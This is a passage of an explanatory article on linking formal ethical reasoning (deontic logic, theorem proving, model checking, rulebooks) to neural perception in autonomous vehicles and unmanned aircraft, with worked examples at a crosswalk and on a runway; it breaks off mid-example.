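# Connecting logic-based ethical reasoning to neural perception in autonomous vehicles and aircraft

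## How sensor data becomes a decision, and where ethical rules would enter

An automated vehicle is a car or aircraft in which software does some or all of the work of the driver or pilot. Much of that work involves ethical choices, such as how close to pass a cyclist and when to give way to a pedestrian. Some researchers in machine ethics, the field that studies how programs can follow moral rules, write such rules in formal logic. They then build an ethical planner, a program that chooses among possible actions by reasoning from those rules. The rules refer to persons, crosswalks and duties, but cameras, radar and the neural networks that interpret their data produce numbers, which are uncertain and sometimes wrong.

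### One moment on the road

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the design that dominated automated driving for more than two decades as a chain of separate modules, each with its own task and a fixed form of output. Autoware, an open-source driving system, is a convenient example because its documentation lists what each module outputs.

A car is traveling at 50 kilometers an hour toward a crosswalk that is 35 meters ahead and has no traffic lights. A child on the sidewalk is walking toward the crosswalk. The car's cameras record images, and its lidar, a laser scanner, measures the distance to every surface its beams hit and produces a cloud of points. None of the pixels or points have been identified as a child yet.

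Next, a neural network detects objects by searching the point cloud for patterns it learned from labeled examples. For each candidate, it outputs a box, a class label and a score between 0 and 1. The default network in Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* covers a square that reaches 76.8 meters from the car in each direction, and it drops candidates that score below 0.35. The network processes each frame separately, so a tracker matches new boxes to old ones, gives each object an identification number and estimates its velocity. The tracker publishes its results ten times a second. If the detector misses the child for a moment, the tracker can estimate the child's position from the existing track. A prediction module then uses the lane map to extend each track into several possible paths, with a confidence for each.

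The planner therefore receives a message like the one below about the child. The fields follow *Perception*, Autoware's specification of this interface, and the values are illustrative.

| Field | Value for the child |
|---|---|
| Object ID | 17 |
| Existence probability | 0.9 |
| Class | PEDESTRIAN 0.7, BICYCLE 0.2, UNKNOWN 0.1 |
| Position | 35 m ahead and 4 m to the right, with an error estimate |
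| Velocity | 1.4 m/s toward the road, with an error estimate |
| Predicted paths | onto the crosswalk, 0.6; along the sidewalk, 0.4 |
| Shape | cylinder, 1.2 m tall |

Along with the object list, the perception system outputs traffic light states, raw obstacle points without class labels, and a grid marking the areas the sensors cannot see.

From this the planner computes a trajectory, usually ten seconds long in steps of 0.1 seconds. That gives about a hundred points, each with a position, velocity and acceleration. Autoware's *Planning component design* assigns traffic rules to separate modules. One of them slows or stops the car for pedestrians who approach or walk on a crosswalk. A validation step, independent of the planning modules, checks the trajectory for collisions and can start an emergency response. Autoware's *Control component design* describes how the controller then turns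 the trajectory into a target steering angle, speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). An adapter converts these into pedal positions, and by then the data represents the child only as a braking value.

### The same moment in an aircraft

Most of an airliner's instruments measure quantities without classifying anything. Pressure probes give airspeed and altitude, and satellite receivers give position. Airliners also carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS II, which queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and uses the replies to track their distance, altitude and bearing, according to a booklet from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). TCAS II divides the distance by the closing speed to calculate the time to closest approach. For example, two aircraft five nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots are 30 seconds from closest approach.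 If the time falls too low, the system recommends a vertical maneuver to the pilot. A separate broadcast service gives pilots the altitude, ground track, speed and distance of aircraft within 15 nautical miles, provided that controllers have those aircraft on radar, according to the FAA.

These measurements can also come with a much stronger guarantee about their error than a detector's score provides. A certified aviation GPS receiver reports a position and a radius around it. According to the FAA's *Frequently Asked Questions* on position broadcasting, the chance that the true position lies outside that radius is on the order of one in ten million. The 0.7 in the table has no comparable guarantee.

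Aircraft instruments also have gaps. TCAS II depends on the altitude that the other aircraft reports, and it gives no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder. None of these instruments can detect a person on the runway. An aircraft that has to avoid harming people on the ground needs cameras and neural perception, so its designers face the same problem as car designers.

### What an ethical planner needs

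An ethical planner needs names for the things around the vehicle, statements about them, a list of available actions and an estimate of each action's consequences. The statements use predicates, which are true or false of particular things. For example, Pedestrian(child1) is true if child1 is a pedestrian.

The rules often use deontic logic, which adds operators for obligation (O), permission (P) and prohibition (F) to ordinary logic. A duty to pedestrians might look like this:

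∀x (Pedestrian(x) ∧ AtCrosswalk(x) → O GiveWay(car, x))

The rule is that, for every x, if x is a pedestrian and x is at the crosswalk, the car ought to give way to x. Given the facts Pedestrian(child1) and AtCrosswalk(child1), the planner can derive that the car ought to give way to child1. Prohibition and permission can both be defined in terms of obligation. An act is forbidden if omitting it is obligatory, and permitted if omitting it is not obligatory. The logic can describe violations because "the car ought to give way" does not imply that the car gives way.

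In standard deontic logic, anything obligatory is also permitted. Two rules that require incompatible actions therefore produce a contradiction, and in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction. Such conflicts occur daily in traffic, so designers of ethical planners rank their rules or add exceptions to them.

Suppose the car near the crosswalk can continue, brake gently or brake hard. For each option, a model of consequences estimates whether the child can cross safely and whether the driver behind can stop in time. The duty to give way rules out continuing. A second rule, against endangering the people behind, favors gentle braking as long as it is enough for the child to cross safely.

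Ethical reasoning could enter Autoware's architecture at three points. In version 2.0, a generator produces candidate trajectories and a selector picks one. An ethical planner could replace the selector, though it could choose only among the generator's candidates. It could also be another planning module alongside the crosswalk module, or a check at the validation stage that can reject a trajectory. The crosswalk module already enforces a duty to pedestrians, but its programmers wrote that duty as a calculation of speeds rather than as a rule that a logic-based planner could weigh against other rules.

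### Everyday choices and rare dilemmas

Public debate about the ethics of automated cars has long centered on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it toward one person. In the versions for cars, the vehicle must hit somebody, and the question is whom it should hit. The vehicle is assumed to know who is present and what each maneuver will do.

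Even ordinary driving raises ethical questions. Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road with a solid center line. It can stay behind and delay traffic, squeeze past within the lane, or cross the line, which gives the cyclist more room but breaks a rule. Moving 30 centimeters to the left shifts some risk from the cyclist to oncoming drivers. Any single pass may hurt nobody, but a fleet makes this choice many thousands of times, so its policy determines who bears the risk.

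*The Folly of Trolleys*, a paper from the US think tank Brookings, uses decision mathematics to criticize the trolley framing. It considers a partially observable Markov decision process the most likely model for an automated vehicle. In such a model the true state of the world is hidden, so the program keeps a probability for each possible state, updates these with every observation, and picks actions by their expected results. The trolley problem does not fit this model because it stipulates known victims and certain outcomes. *Autonomous Vehicles and Avoiding the Trolley (Dilemma)* reaches a similar position through ethics and ranks machine perception and classification among the more pressing issues. These arguments about framing do not show that unavoidable harm never occurs, so a rule set still has to rank its duties for cases where it cannot satisfy all of them. But since almost no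 trip involves a dilemma, a planner that handles the cyclist well would be useful far more often than one that works only for dilemmas.

### Four gaps between the message and the rule

Even in the example of the child at the crosswalk, there are four gaps between the message in the table and the premises of the rule: grounding, uncertainty, time and missing concepts.

Grounding means linking a name or predicate in the logic to the sensor data that makes it true, and keeping that link as the scene changes. The rule refers to child1, but the message lists the child as object 17, so the system must link the two. If the child passes behind a parked van, the tracker may delete the track and later open another under a new number, leaving the planner with conclusions about child1 that no longer refer to any tracked object. Predicates need grounding too. The message contains coordinates, so somebody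 must decide how near to the curb a person has to be for AtCrosswalk to be true. A wide zone makes the car stop for people waiting for a bus, while a narrow one makes it react too late to children who run.

Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, use a logic program to correct perception errors in simulated driving. The program contains no ethical rules, but it needs the same kind of input as they would. The researchers note that cameras, lidar and radar yield only low-level information, which a reasoning system can hardly use directly. Several neural networks therefore process the sensor data first, and their outputs become facts that list each object's number, maneuver, velocity and coordinates for each video frame. Hand-written rules then derive statements such as "the light is red"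 from these facts, for example because a vehicle ahead has stopped at the intersection. Sheth, Roy and Gaur (2023), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, call it "lifting" when symbols are extracted from neural networks for a separate reasoner. The opposite approach compresses symbolic knowledge so that a neural network can absorb it. Both approaches are neurosymbolic, meaning that they combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

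Uncertainty remains a problem even after every predicate has been defined. Logic treats Pedestrian(child1) as true or false, but the network assigns it a probability of 0.7. The planner can treat any statement with a probability above a threshold, say 0.5, as true, but whether the car has a duty to give way can then depend on where in the calculation an engineer applies the threshold. In the example, all three relevant probabilities pass individually: 0.9 that the object exists, 0.7 that it is a pedestrian and 0.6 that its path leads onto the crosswalk. The duty therefore applies. But if the errors are independent, the probability that all three statements are true is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.38. If the planner applies the same threshold to this combined probability instead, it concludes that no pedestrian is about to enter the crosswalk, and the duty does not apply.

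A single score also combines different kinds of uncertainty. Kimbrell and colleagues separate aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness, from epistemic uncertainty, which arises when an object resembles nothing in the training data. The distinction matters for ethics because a careful driver who cannot make out what is ahead slows down rather than acting on the most likely guess.

The braking distance determines how much time is available before braking must begin. To stop gently, at 3 meters per second squared, the car in the example needs about 32 of its 35 meters. That leaves 0.2 seconds, or two tracker updates, for detection, tracking, reasoning and the response of the brakes. An emergency stop at twice that deceleration leaves about 1.4 seconds. No program can settle every question in full first-order logic in finite time, so a designer has to restrict the language or set a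 deadline, and choose what the car does if the deadline passes without an answer. Evidence can also take longer to gather than a decision allows. For example, Kimbrell and colleagues recognize collective behavior by grouping the maneuvers of nearby vehicles over a sliding window of 20 seconds.

Missing concepts are ethically relevant facts that no detector was trained to report. Autoware's *Perception component design* lists the twelve classes that its detectors can output: unknown, car, truck, bus, trailer, motorcycle, bicycle, pedestrian, animal, hazard, and two for objects that a car can drive over or under. None of them identifies a child, an ambulance or a police officer directing traffic, so a planner rule requiring extra caution around children would never apply. An engineer could use the height in the detector's output to identify children, but an adult in a wheelchair may also measure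 1.2 meters. In the narrative review *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, Kapse (2026) notes more generally that detectors typically output a box and a label and leave out context that later decisions could use. More labeled images would help with some concepts, but others, such as whether the driver behind is paying attention, may be undetectable by any sensor on the vehicle.

### When there is no object list

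All of this assumes a chain of steps with a readable message between sensing and control. End-to-end driving replaces the chain with one jointly trained network that maps sensor data to a path or to control commands. One reason developers want this is that engineers cannot write a rule for every rare situation, as Nebot and Berrio Perez point out. Kapse adds that in a modular system, one misread traffic light can cause errors in later modules and end in a collision. According to the 2026 survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, engineers may also tune a perception module for detection scores that have little to do with good planning. Joint training adjusts every part toward the final driving behavior. However, Kapse writes that engineers often cannot trace the source of an error or justify a decision in an end-to-end system.

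How much this hinders an ethical planner depends on the design, because, according to the survey, people apply the term "end-to-end" to very different systems. A learned planner can still use the object list. The one that Autoware 2.0 offers as an alternative to its rule-based planner reads the tracked objects and passes its trajectory to the same validator. At the other extreme, *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes a network that maps a camera image, some vehicle measurements and a command such as "turn left" directly to an action. Such a network outputs no objects to which a rule could apply, so its output gives no starting point for grounding the rule's terms.

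Some networks fall between these, learning to detect objects as an auxiliary task alongside driving. They output a list of objects that a logic could read, but the driving decision may not depend on that list. The network could brake for a child who isn't on the list, or list the child and drive on. A planner that read only the list would be wrong about the car's behavior in both cases.

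## Formal theory: what has been proved about ethical planners

If an ethical planner receives a list of facts that it can use, logicians can ask whether it always chooses the action that its rules require. This question has an exact answer because the rules and facts are symbols and the planner is a program that manipulates them. At Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu use a theorem prover to show whether a particular action is permissible. In Britain, Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues check a decision program by searching through everything it can do. Engineers at the self-driving company nuTonomy proved properties of how a car ranks its rules.

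### A logic of perception, belief and duty

*Toward a general logicist methodology for engineering ethically correct robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) set the aim of the Rensselaer program: a robot should perform only actions it can prove permissible in a deontic logic that people have selected. In the program's four general steps, people choose an ethical code, logicians write it in a formal language, an automated prover reasons with it, and engineers build the result into the robot's basic software.

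The formal language is the deontic cognitive event calculus. Its core is the event calculus, an older logic for tracking change. In the event calculus, happens(e, t) means that event e happens at time t, and holds(f, t) means that condition f is true at time t. Axioms state which events start and end which conditions. For example, a program can derive where a trolley will be at time 23 if nobody acts, given its position at time 0 and an axiom about its motion.

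The calculus adds operators for what an agent perceives, knows, believes, intends and ought to do. An agent here is any person or program that acts.

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P(a, t, φ) | Agent a perceives at time t that φ |
| K(a, t, φ) | Agent a knows at time t that φ |
| B(a, t, φ) | Agent a believes at time t that φ |
| I(a, t, φ) | Agent a intends at time t that φ |
| O(a, t, σ, χ) | In situation σ, agent a ought at time t to see to it that χ |

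Because φ can contain operators, the language can express that a car believes a cyclist intends to turn. The duty operator takes a situation as well as an action. According to *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017), including the situation blocks the well-known contradictions of standard deontic logic.

Rules of inference connect the operators. If an agent perceives φ, it knows φ, and if it knows φ, it believes φ. If an agent has a duty in situation σ and believes both that it is in σ and that it has this duty, the prover can derive that it intends to fulfill the duty.

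Another rule states that whatever an agent knows is true. Since the calculus also says that whatever an agent perceives, it also knows, perception has to be infallible, which neural perception is not. If a detector labels a child as a bicycle and an engineer enters the label as something the car perceives, the prover will derive that the object really is a bicycle. The engineer could enter the label as a belief instead, since the calculus allows false beliefs, but the 2017 version does not grade beliefs by strength, as later versions do.

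### How ShadowProver works

Operators such as K make automated proof harder. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give the example of an agent who knows that the killer is the owner of a certain knife. Moe owns the knife, but the agent does not know that Moe is the killer. First-order logic lets a prover replace any name with another name for the same thing, so a prover that treats "knows" as an ordinary predicate will replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe". It then derives that the agent knows Moe is the killer, which contradicts a premise. A car could produce the same contradiction if its planner knew that object 17 was near the curb but not that object 17 was child1.

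One way to avoid this is to write all the proof rules in first-order logic, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call that method "excruciatingly slow". Their own program, ShadowProver, alternates between two steps. First, it replaces each formula that begins with an operator with a single opaque symbol, its shadow, so that no name inside the formula can change, and runs a standard first-order prover on the result. Second, it applies the rules for the operators, for example to derive a belief from knowledge, and returns to the first-order prover with the new formulas.

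### Double effect as a set of tests

The 2017 paper uses this machinery to automate the doctrine of double effect, an old principle about actions with both good and bad effects. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord chose the doctrine partly because people's judgments about trolley problems followed it in experiments, whatever their ethical views.

Let Γ be the set of all formulas the planner has been given about the world and its duties. A utility function μ assigns a number to each condition at each time, positive for good and negative for bad. An action α at time t complies with the doctrine, up to a time horizon H, if it passes four tests.

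| Test | What the program checks |
|---|---|
| Not forbidden | The prover cannot derive from Γ a duty not to perform α |
| Net benefit | The total utility of the conditions that α starts, minus that of the conditions it ends, exceeds a threshold γ |
| Intention | The prover can derive that the agent intends at least one good effect, and cannot derive that it intends any bad effect |
| Means | No bad effect of α is a means to a good effect |

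Written out, the test for net benefit is:

Σ (from y = t+1 to H) [ Σ μ(f, y) over the conditions α starts − Σ μ(f, y) over the conditions α ends ] > γ

To decide whether a harm is a means to a good effect, the program removes every formula that mentions the people or things involved in the harm. If the good effect no longer follows, the program counts the harm as a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that this definition is far from perfect. It gives odd results when both effects involve the same object, such as a bat hitting a window and the window breaking.

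An action passes the prohibition test when the prover finds no proof that it is forbidden, so missing information can make an action permissible. Suppose Γ contains a rule against driving at pedestrians but no statement that the object ahead is a pedestrian. The prover then finds no prohibition, and the car may continue. If the prover is still searching when the planner's deadline passes, designers have to decide whether the action counts as permitted.

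Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's informal version of the doctrine also has an unavoidability clause, under which an agent whose action has bad effects would rather be in a different situation where it did not have to act. Testing this requires reasoning about situations that do not exist, which is computationally hard, and they left it for future work. Without the clause, the program assesses each action on its own. If a runaway trolley also had a brake that would stop it without hurting anyone, diverting the trolley toward one person to save two could still pass all the tests, unless another rule in Γ forbade it.

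### Two trolley problems and their running times

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord ran the tests on two versions of the trolley problem. In both, a trolley on track 1 will kill two people unless the agent acts. In the switch version, the agent can divert the trolley to track 2, where it will kill one person. In the push version, the agent can stop the trolley by pushing that person in front of it. Each death has a utility of −1, and the threshold γ is 0.5.

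The two versions differ only in the means test. If the program removes the person on track 2, the switch still saves the other two. If it removes the person the agent would push, nothing stops the trolley. The program therefore permits the switch and rejects the push.

| Measure | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in Γ | 39 | 38 |
| Simulating what happens without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
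| Simulating what happens with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Means test | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |

The tests for prohibition and intention took another 0.57 seconds for both versions together. For the switch, the steps in the table alone add up to about 2.2 seconds, while the car approaching the crosswalk had at most about 1.4 seconds to spare. The proofs ran on a research prototype, and faster hardware and specialized code could shorten them. But a street scene would need many more formulas than a trolley problem in which every position is known and every outcome is certain. The program was also given the duty to save the two people as a premise, so it did not have to derive it.

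Checking compliance with the doctrine also requires information that an observer cannot get from a vehicle's behavior. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two automated cars that each have to hit either a human or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so, so only the other complies with the doctrine. A verifier therefore needs access to at least a system's intentions and prohibitions. They call this the gray-box requirement. They consider it impossible to verify a system that maps percepts to actions with nothing readable in between, as the most extreme end-to-end driving networks do.

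They also sketch how a partially observable Markov decision process could meet the requirement. Designers would split each state into variables, each with its own utility, and specify goal states from which a program could infer intentions. This remains a sketch, and the 2017 formalization does not handle uncertainty.

### Ethical checks in the operating system

The last of the four steps concerns where in a robot's software the ethical reasoning belongs. In *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems* (2015), Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that ethical control will be "at best dangerously brittle" unless engineers build it in at the operating-system level. *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* describes a robot as a substrate, similar to an operating system, that nobody can remove or modify, but on which engineers can install and remove modules.

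If the ethical check is only a module, an update can delete it and another module may bypass it. A check in the substrate could stop commands from any module. In a car, however, the data that reaches the throttle and brake controls no longer identifies a child as a child. An ethical check at that level would therefore need its own information from the perception system, and it could still fail if the detector missed the child.

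### Ethan and the runway

Dennis and Fisher's group began with aviation. Their paper *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013) presents Ethan, a language for programming the agent that makes an unmanned aircraft's high-level decisions. An Ethan agent has goals, plans and beliefs. A belief is a statement that the agent currently treats as true, even if it is false.

In normal flight, an Ethan agent follows plans that are assumed to have been verified already against the Rules of the Air, the traffic rules for pilots. It reasons about ethics only when no plan applies or a plan has failed. The agent then sends its goal and a list of ethical concerns to an external planner, which returns new plans, each labelled with the concerns it might violate. The agent selects the most ethical plan.

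The agent compares plans by the gravest concern each might violate and chooses the plan for which that concern is less grave. If plans tie, the agent counts the violations at that rank, then works down the ranks until it finds a difference. This method always yields a choice, even when every option is bad. By contrast, a robot restricted to provably permissible actions might have no option left in a situation where it must act, such as when an aircraft is rolling without brakes.

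The test scenarios came from discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. In one, an unmanned aircraft is lining up for takeoff when its brakes fail. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, and an airport employee has strayed onto the right side. The policy ranks four concerns from least to most grave: damaging the agent's own aircraft (1), hitting airport equipment (2), hitting people (3) and hitting a manned aircraft (4).

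| Route | Label if the employee is known | Gravest | Label if the employee is missed | Gravest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | own aircraft, runway lights | 2 | own aircraft, runway lights | 2 |
| Right | own aircraft, person | 3 | own aircraft | 1 |
| Straight on | manned aircraft | 4 | manned aircraft | 4 |

When the employee is on the list, the agent turns left. It accepts damage to its own aircraft and the runway lights because the other routes risk hitting a person or a manned aircraft.

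Now suppose the cameras miss the employee, so the agent has no belief about a person on the runway. The planner's label for the right turn then lists only damage to the agent's own aircraft. The right turn is now the best option, and the aircraft turns toward the employee. The agent has still chosen the plan with the least grave violation according to the labels it received, so a proof that it always does so remains valid in both cases.

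The labels can be wrong even when perception works. In the scenario, runway lights stand on both sides, but the label for the right turn omits them. If that label had included the lights, the left and right turns would have tied once the employee disappeared from the agent's beliefs. The ranking method cannot detect such an omission.

### What model checking established

Dennis and colleagues verify their agents by model checking, an automatic search through every reachable state of a model to see whether a stated property always holds. Dennis's slides *Verifiable Machine Ethics* (2023) give the example of a robot with two rules. If it believes there is an obstacle, it stops, and if it believes there is a path, it follows the path. The checker runs the decision program on all four combinations of these beliefs being present or absent, and confirms that the robot tries to stop whenever it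 believes there is an obstacle. It does not check how sensor data is converted into beliefs or how the robot executes the command.

The 2013 paper applies the checker to a scenario with an intruder aircraft, not to the brake failure. The intruder approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, but the intruder keeps coming. The external planner then offers three plans. A left turn breaks the right-turn rule (rank 2). Returning to base risks a collision with another aircraft (rank 4). An emergency landing carries the same collision risk, breaks a rule about flying height (rank 2), and might hit objects on the ground (rank 3). The agent first tries the left turn and, if that fails, returns to base.

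The checker let the intruder appear or disappear at any point and let each plan succeed or fail. It confirmed four properties, one for each concern. In the version for collisions with aircraft, □ means "always" and B means "the agent believes":

□ (B concern(aircraft) → B others_violate([aircraft]))

In words, if the agent believes that its chosen plan might cause a collision with an aircraft, it also believes that every untried plan might do so. Together, the four properties establish that the agent never accepts a violation while an untried plan has only less serious ones. Each check took 21 to 25 seconds and covered 54 states. The formula refers only to the agent's beliefs, not to where the intruder actually is.

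The model had only 54 states, and Dennis and colleagues left open how well the method scales. They also had no working planner to supply the options, so they wrote stand-ins with hard-coded plans and labels for each scenario. A real planner would have to predict the consequences of each route from perception data, which is where most of the uncertainty lies.

Other checks varied more of the input. One, according to Dennis's slides, used anonymous plans and tried every combination of violated concerns, to confirm that the aircraft always selected the least unethical choice. That search covers the runway labels both with and without the employee. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) state the result relative to the agent's beliefs, so that the agent chooses, "to the best of its beliefs, the most ethical available plan". Ghosh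 and Smith (2025) continued this line of work in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, building a model-checking prototype around obligatory, permissible and forbidden actions.

### Rulebooks: partial rankings and degrees of violation

Ethan requires a complete ranking of the concerns in each context, such as takeoff or landing. If two contexts overlap, one may rank harm to people against damage to property while the other ranks harm to people against harm to animals. The agent then has no basis for comparing property with animals. Ethan also treats every violation as all or nothing, so a scratched wing tip counts the same as a destroyed aircraft.

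*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) introduces rulebooks, which remove both restrictions. A rule is a function r that assigns each possible outcome x a number r(x), which is zero for full compliance and grows with the severity of the violation. For a speed limit, the number can be the time spent above the limit. For a collision, it can be the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so braking reduces the violation even when the car cannot avoid hitting someone.

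Designers can rank one rule above another, give them equal rank or leave them incomparable. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if this condition holds for every rule r:

r(x) > r(y) → there is a higher-priority rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y)

In other words, x may do worse than y on a rule only if it does better on a more important one.

Censi and colleagues apply this to a car with an obstacle in its lane and four possible paths. Path A stays blocked behind the obstacle. Path B passes the obstacle within the lane, but too closely. Paths C and D cross the lane line and leave enough room, and D is longer than C. Getting past the obstacle has the highest priority and a short path the lowest. Clearance and lane keeping lie between them, and neither outranks the other. The rulebook ranks A last and C above D, but it does not rank B against C. If designers place clearance above lane keeping,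 C wins, and if they do the opposite, B wins. The same choice arises when a car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road. In both cases, the rulebook shows which priority someone has to decide but leaves the decision open.

This way of comparing outcomes is provably transitive, so a car can never rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Three changes to a rulebook also provably never reverse an existing strict preference: adding a missing priority between two rules, merging rules of equal rank, and adding a new rule at the bottom. A regulator could therefore issue a short rulebook and let manufacturers refine it in these ways.

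These theorems can't show which of two consistent rulebooks is better. Censi and colleagues compared two such rulebooks in a planning experiment. They made the planner treat two vehicles as having suddenly appeared about 12 meters ahead, moving toward the car at 1 meter per second. The car was traveling at 9.5 meters per second and the researchers had limited its braking to 3.5 meters per second squared, so it needed almost 13 meters to stop and could not avoid a collision. With a single rule against all collisions, the car swerved into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because the longer path gave it more distance to brake. When a rule against at-fault collisions took priority, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way, at a higher impact speed.

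Rulebooks came closer to ordinary engineering practice than the other designs in this section. Censi and colleagues report that nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules for a limited operating area. They estimate that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. Rulebooks are probably easier to build into a car because a violation score is a number computed from a trajectory, a form that motion planners already use. Engineers don't first have to turn every position and speed into a true-or-false statement.

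Later work changed both the ranking of rules and the treatment of uncertainty. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) groups rules of equal priority into classes and ranks all the classes, so any two rules can be compared. This requires designers to settle every priority in advance.

Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, addresses a more basic limitation. The original rulebooks compare complete outcomes, but a car has to choose before it knows what other people will do. Its own choice also affects them, since a pedestrian is more likely to cross if the car slows down. In the new version, each rule has a risk measure ρ, such as the average or the worst case, and a tolerated level γ. The violation score of a planned trajectory τ becomes:

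max{ρ(r, τ) − γ, 0}

Suppose that driving on carries a 5 percent chance of hitting a child at 40 kilometers an hour, and that the rule measures violations by impact speed. The average violation is then 2 kilometers an hour, and the worst case is 40. If the tolerated level is 3 kilometers an hour, driving on complies fully when the designers have chosen to use the average, but violates the rule by 37 kilometers an hour when they have chosen the worst case.

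Wongpiromsarn proves that the result is again a rulebook, so the guarantee against circular preferences still holds. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (September 2026) extends the risk-aware approach to optimal control, the calculation of the best control commands over time. The method still needs a probability for each scenario. When the sensors miss a child, the risk calculation includes that child only if the designers added scenarios with undetected people.

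### What a proof covers and what it assumes

Model checking covers every case in the model, including rare combinations that testing might never cover, such as a brake failure with a person on the runway. Fisher (2015) says in workshop slides that verifying the agent shows what the system tries to do and why, but not what it does.

The system's behavior also depends on perception. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* argues that even a robot whose ethical reasoner never made a mistake could behave unethically if it translated its perceptions into the wrong facts. Dennis lists this problem, getting the information needed to start ethical reasoning, among the open questions of her field. The proofs also assume that the planner offers the right options. If nobody programmed a route that harms no one, the agent will choose the least bad of the routes it has, and the verified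 property will still hold.

Even when a program has perfect facts and a complete list of options, its ethical rules may not express what its designers meant. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics*, report an example from their own work, a smart home that controls the lights and can tell its residents to evacuate. Its program used a version of the doctrine of double effect, which forbids using a bad effect as a means to a good one. The designers gave the lights being on a utility of −1, because they use electricity, and people being safe a utility of 10. At night during a fire, the house should turn on the lights and evacuate everyone. However, the program applied the doctrine correctly and found the evacuation impermissible, because people need light to find their way out, which made using electricity a means to saving them.

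Given the same utilities, the evacuation would apparently fail Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's means test too, because nobody gets out without the lights. The designers of the smart home could not agree on how to fix this problem. Dennis and Fisher now lean toward treating electricity use as a separate consequence of the lights being on, so that the light itself is no longer a harm.

Dennis and Fisher argue that an explicit set of rules can need verification even after the people affected have read and approved it, which some researchers deny. In their smart home example, each rule looks reasonable and the fault appears only when the program combines them. They distinguish verification, which checks whether the designers built the system correctly, from validation, which checks whether they built the correct system. The proof that an aircraft always selects the least unethical plan is an example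 of verification.

For validation, they check scenarios for which people have already decided the right answer. In a scenario about an aircraft low on fuel, for example, the model checker tried every combination of available landing sites and confirmed that the aircraft landed on a public road only if no empty field was available. Such checks work where people agree on the answer, as almost everyone would that a burning house should be evacuated. Dennis and Fisher point out that there is no such agreement for many trolley problems.

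## Turning neural network outputs into statements logic can use

Proofs about ethical planners start from beliefs such as "a person is on the runway", but a detector outputs only a score. Engineers need a procedure that turns the score into something a planner can reason from. Researchers have proposed procedures ranging from a simple cutoff to logics that calculate with probabilities. All of them depend on numbers that do not come from the ethical theory, and these numbers can determine whom the vehicle puts at risk.

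### A person who may be on the runway

In the earlier example, an unmanned aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. A left turn damages the aircraft and the runway lights. A right turn damages only the aircraft, unless an airport employee is in the way. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector gives a probability p = 0.3 that someone is there, and that the designers assign a penalty of 1 to damaging the aircraft, 10 to damaging the lights and 10,000 to hitting a person.

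| Route | Cost if nobody is there | Cost if a person is there | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Right | 1 | 10,001 | 3,001 |

The simplest procedure is a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the system treats "a person is on the right" as false, compares 1 with 11, and turns the aircraft toward the employee. At 0.2, it treats the statement as true and turns left. The planner does not receive the score, so it cannot treat 0.51 differently from 0.99. A perception engineer may also set the threshold without knowing what the planner will do with the result. Autoware's default detector drops candidates below 0.35, so this employee would not appear in the message to the planner. A very low threshold for every object would instead make the vehicle brake for shadows and plastic bags, which would endanger the people behind it.

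The planner can instead keep the probability p and compare the expected harm of each turn. The left turn is then better, with an expected harm of 11 against 3,001 for the right turn. The right turn is better only if 1 + 10,000p is less than 11, so p must be below 0.001. This limit is also a threshold, but it is derived from the stakes by dividing the extra harm from the left turn (10) by the harm of hitting a person (10,000).

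The weak point is the choice of costs. Ethan's policy ranks hitting people as graver than hitting equipment, but it doesn't determine how much graver. Costs of 10,000 and 10 fit that ranking, and so do costs of 20 and 10. If hitting a person costs 20, the right turn has an expected cost of 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7, and the aircraft turns toward the employee.

Designers can avoid assigning numerical weights to harms by keeping the ranking strict. The planner then compares the probabilities of hitting a person first and considers damage to equipment only if those probabilities are equal. With p = 0.3 for a person on the right and nobody on the left, it turns left. But it also turns left if the detector gives 0.00001 for a person on the left and 0.00002 for one on the right, wrecking the lights to avoid an extra risk of one in 100,000. Detector scores are almost never exactly equal, so the lower ranks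 would hardly ever affect the decision, and noise in the fifth decimal place could determine the route.

Fixing this by treating small differences as ties can produce circular preferences. Suppose the tolerance is 0.001 and there are three routes.

| Route | Probability of hitting a person | Damage to equipment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 12 |
| B | 0.0008 | 6 |
| C | 0.0016 | 1 |

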